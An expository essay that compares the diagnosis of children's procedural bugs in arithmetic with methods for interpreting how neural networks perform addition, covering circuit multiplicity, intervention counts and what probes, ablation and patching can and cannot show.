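The first is correct and the other two are 100 too high. The pupil seems to carry correctly but then add the same carry again in every column further left. In 328 + 917, the units make 15, so 1 goes into the tens, where 2 + 1 + 1 makes 4. The pupil then adds the 1 again in the hundreds, where 3 + 9 + 1 makes 13. This explanation predicts the answers to new sums, such as 1361 for 446 + 815 and 700 for 201 + 399. A child might make this mistake by counting carries on the fingers and forgetting to fold them back down.

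Another pupil usually wrote down the carry and dropped the units digit when a column added up to 10 or more. For much of the school year, his teacher thought his errors were random. For a word problem that required 2975 + 1828, he answered 3191. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he also had trouble with word problems, although he had chosen the right calculation.

Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, built a computer system to find such faulty procedures, which they call bugs. Brown and VanLehn (1980) explain in *Repair Theory* that saying a pupil has a bug means predicting both which problems the pupil will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers, so the standard of proof is high.

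Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, summarises how well this worked for 1,325 pupils who took a 15-problem subtraction test. On more than 20% of the answer sheets, every answer was exactly what a single bug would produce. Another 20% or so fitted a bug closely but not perfectly. The analysis also found 107 pupils who could not borrow from a zero. They missed all six problems that required this and scored 60%, so their marks alone had suggested a general weakness.

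The choice of problems mattered as much as it does for networks. One common bug is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. Another is to add 10 to the top digit without taking 1 from the next column. Both bugs give 125 for 143 − 28, instead of the correct 115. The problem 143 − 29 distinguishes them, because the first bug gives 126 and the second gives 124.

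The method had two main weaknesses. First, many children's answers did not fit any known bug. According to the abstract of *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, programs that diagnosed subtraction from answers alone failed for about half the children they analysed. Second, the list of known bugs kept growing, and by the end of 1979 Brown and VanLehn had observed 89 in subtraction. A program can only choose among the procedures on its list, so a good match does not rule out a procedure that nobody has thought of.

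The other weakness was that some pupils' bugs changed. Brown and VanLehn describe pupils who seemed to have one bug on a test and a different one a few days later, and a few who switched during a single test. Others kept the same bug for months. At the time, the evidence for changes between tests was anecdotal. VanLehn's later explanation, quoted in an online summary also titled *Repair Theory*, is that the underlying procedure is stable but incomplete. When pupils reach a step they don't know how to do, they improvise, and different improvisations look like different bugs.

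Researchers who study networks have an advantage here, because a checkpoint does not change while they test it. They can give it thousands of carefully chosen sums instead of 15, and with greedy decoding it will answer the same sum the same way each time. But a network's procedure may change between checkpoints, so pooling several checkpoints could mix two kinds of systematic error into a pattern that the network never produced at any one time. It would be safer to compare each checkpoint separately with a list of candidate procedures, fit the list on one set of sums, and then predict the wrong digits on another.

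### When internal evidence fits several explanations

Researchers who look inside a network may still find more than one explanation of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a very small network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers with three neurons each, so a program could check every possible circuit. It found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were 535.8 ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logical operations such as AND and OR.

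Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms that compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks whether the first input is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. The researchers searched the network for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate results, and required that swapping activations between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm implied. They found 159 mappings that passed this test, including some for each algorithm.

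Larger networks allowed even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

These figures overstate how many different algorithms fit. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, a difference that does not matter if the question is only whether a network carries. A circuit that works on its own also may not be the part that the full network depends on, so ablation might rule out some of the 85. The networks were tiny, and the researchers acknowledge that large language models might behave differently, although they argue that the problem's disappearance would then need explaining. Still, the result shows that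 a perfect score on a swapping test does not prove that only one algorithm fits.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation and how the researcher words the claim. Méloux and colleagues point out that a researcher who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that makes this possible. One successful example is enough to establish that some set of two units can carry this information, even if several sets would do. To claim that these two units are the only ones that can, the researcher must test all the others.

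He et al. counted the interventions needed to establish the two kinds of claim in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They established 220 of 223 claims that a certain number of attention heads was enough to carry an answer, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Showing that no single head was enough took about 1,000 interventions per model, and showing that no pair was enough took between 100,000 and 300,000.

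They also found that the usual shortcut, accepting an estimate of each circuit's success rate from a batch of examples, is often wrong near the threshold. In tests on six smaller models where the best circuit fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, this method accepted the claim 38% of the time with 100 examples and 16% of the time with 2,000. Patching studies that use a few dozen pairs can therefore provide evidence of a large effect, but they can't reliably distinguish between circuits that perform almost equally well.

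### What each kind of evidence supports

The next table applies these limits to possible results from an addition network, assuming each result holds for many sums of the same kind.

| Evidence | Possible result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-digit learning curves | The thousands error falls before the units error | The learning order in these training runs | The computing order and the algorithm |
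| Accuracy on matched sums | The network gets both 444 + 555 and 445 + 555 right | The thousands digit depends on the units digits | How the network uses them |
| The wrong digits | It answers 246 + 155 with 301 | One-column lookahead fits better than adding without carrying, which gives 391 | Other procedures that give 301 |
| Probabilities of correct digits | It is less certain in 251 + 150 than in 251 + 140 | A noisy carry estimate fits better than lookahead | Other causes of the same uncertainty |
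| Probe | A classifier can read the carry from the activations | Information about the carry is present | Whether the network uses it |
| Ablation | Disabling a head causes errors only in sums with a carry | The network needs the head for those sums | What the head calculates |
| Patching | Copying an activation changes the answer as a different carry would | That activation can control the answer in this way | Whether other activations or algorithms fit equally well |

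None of these results gives the computing order directly, but a series of patches could. Suppose a six-layer network in plain format is about to write the first digit of 444 + 555 = 0999. A researcher could replace the activations at the units digit of the first operand with those from 445 + 555 = 1000. If making the swap after the first layer changes the first digit from 0 to 1, but making it after the third has no effect, the network must have passed on the information from that digit between those layers. Repeating the test with the tens and hundreds digits, using pairs of sums in which those digits change the answer, would show which columns the network reads first.
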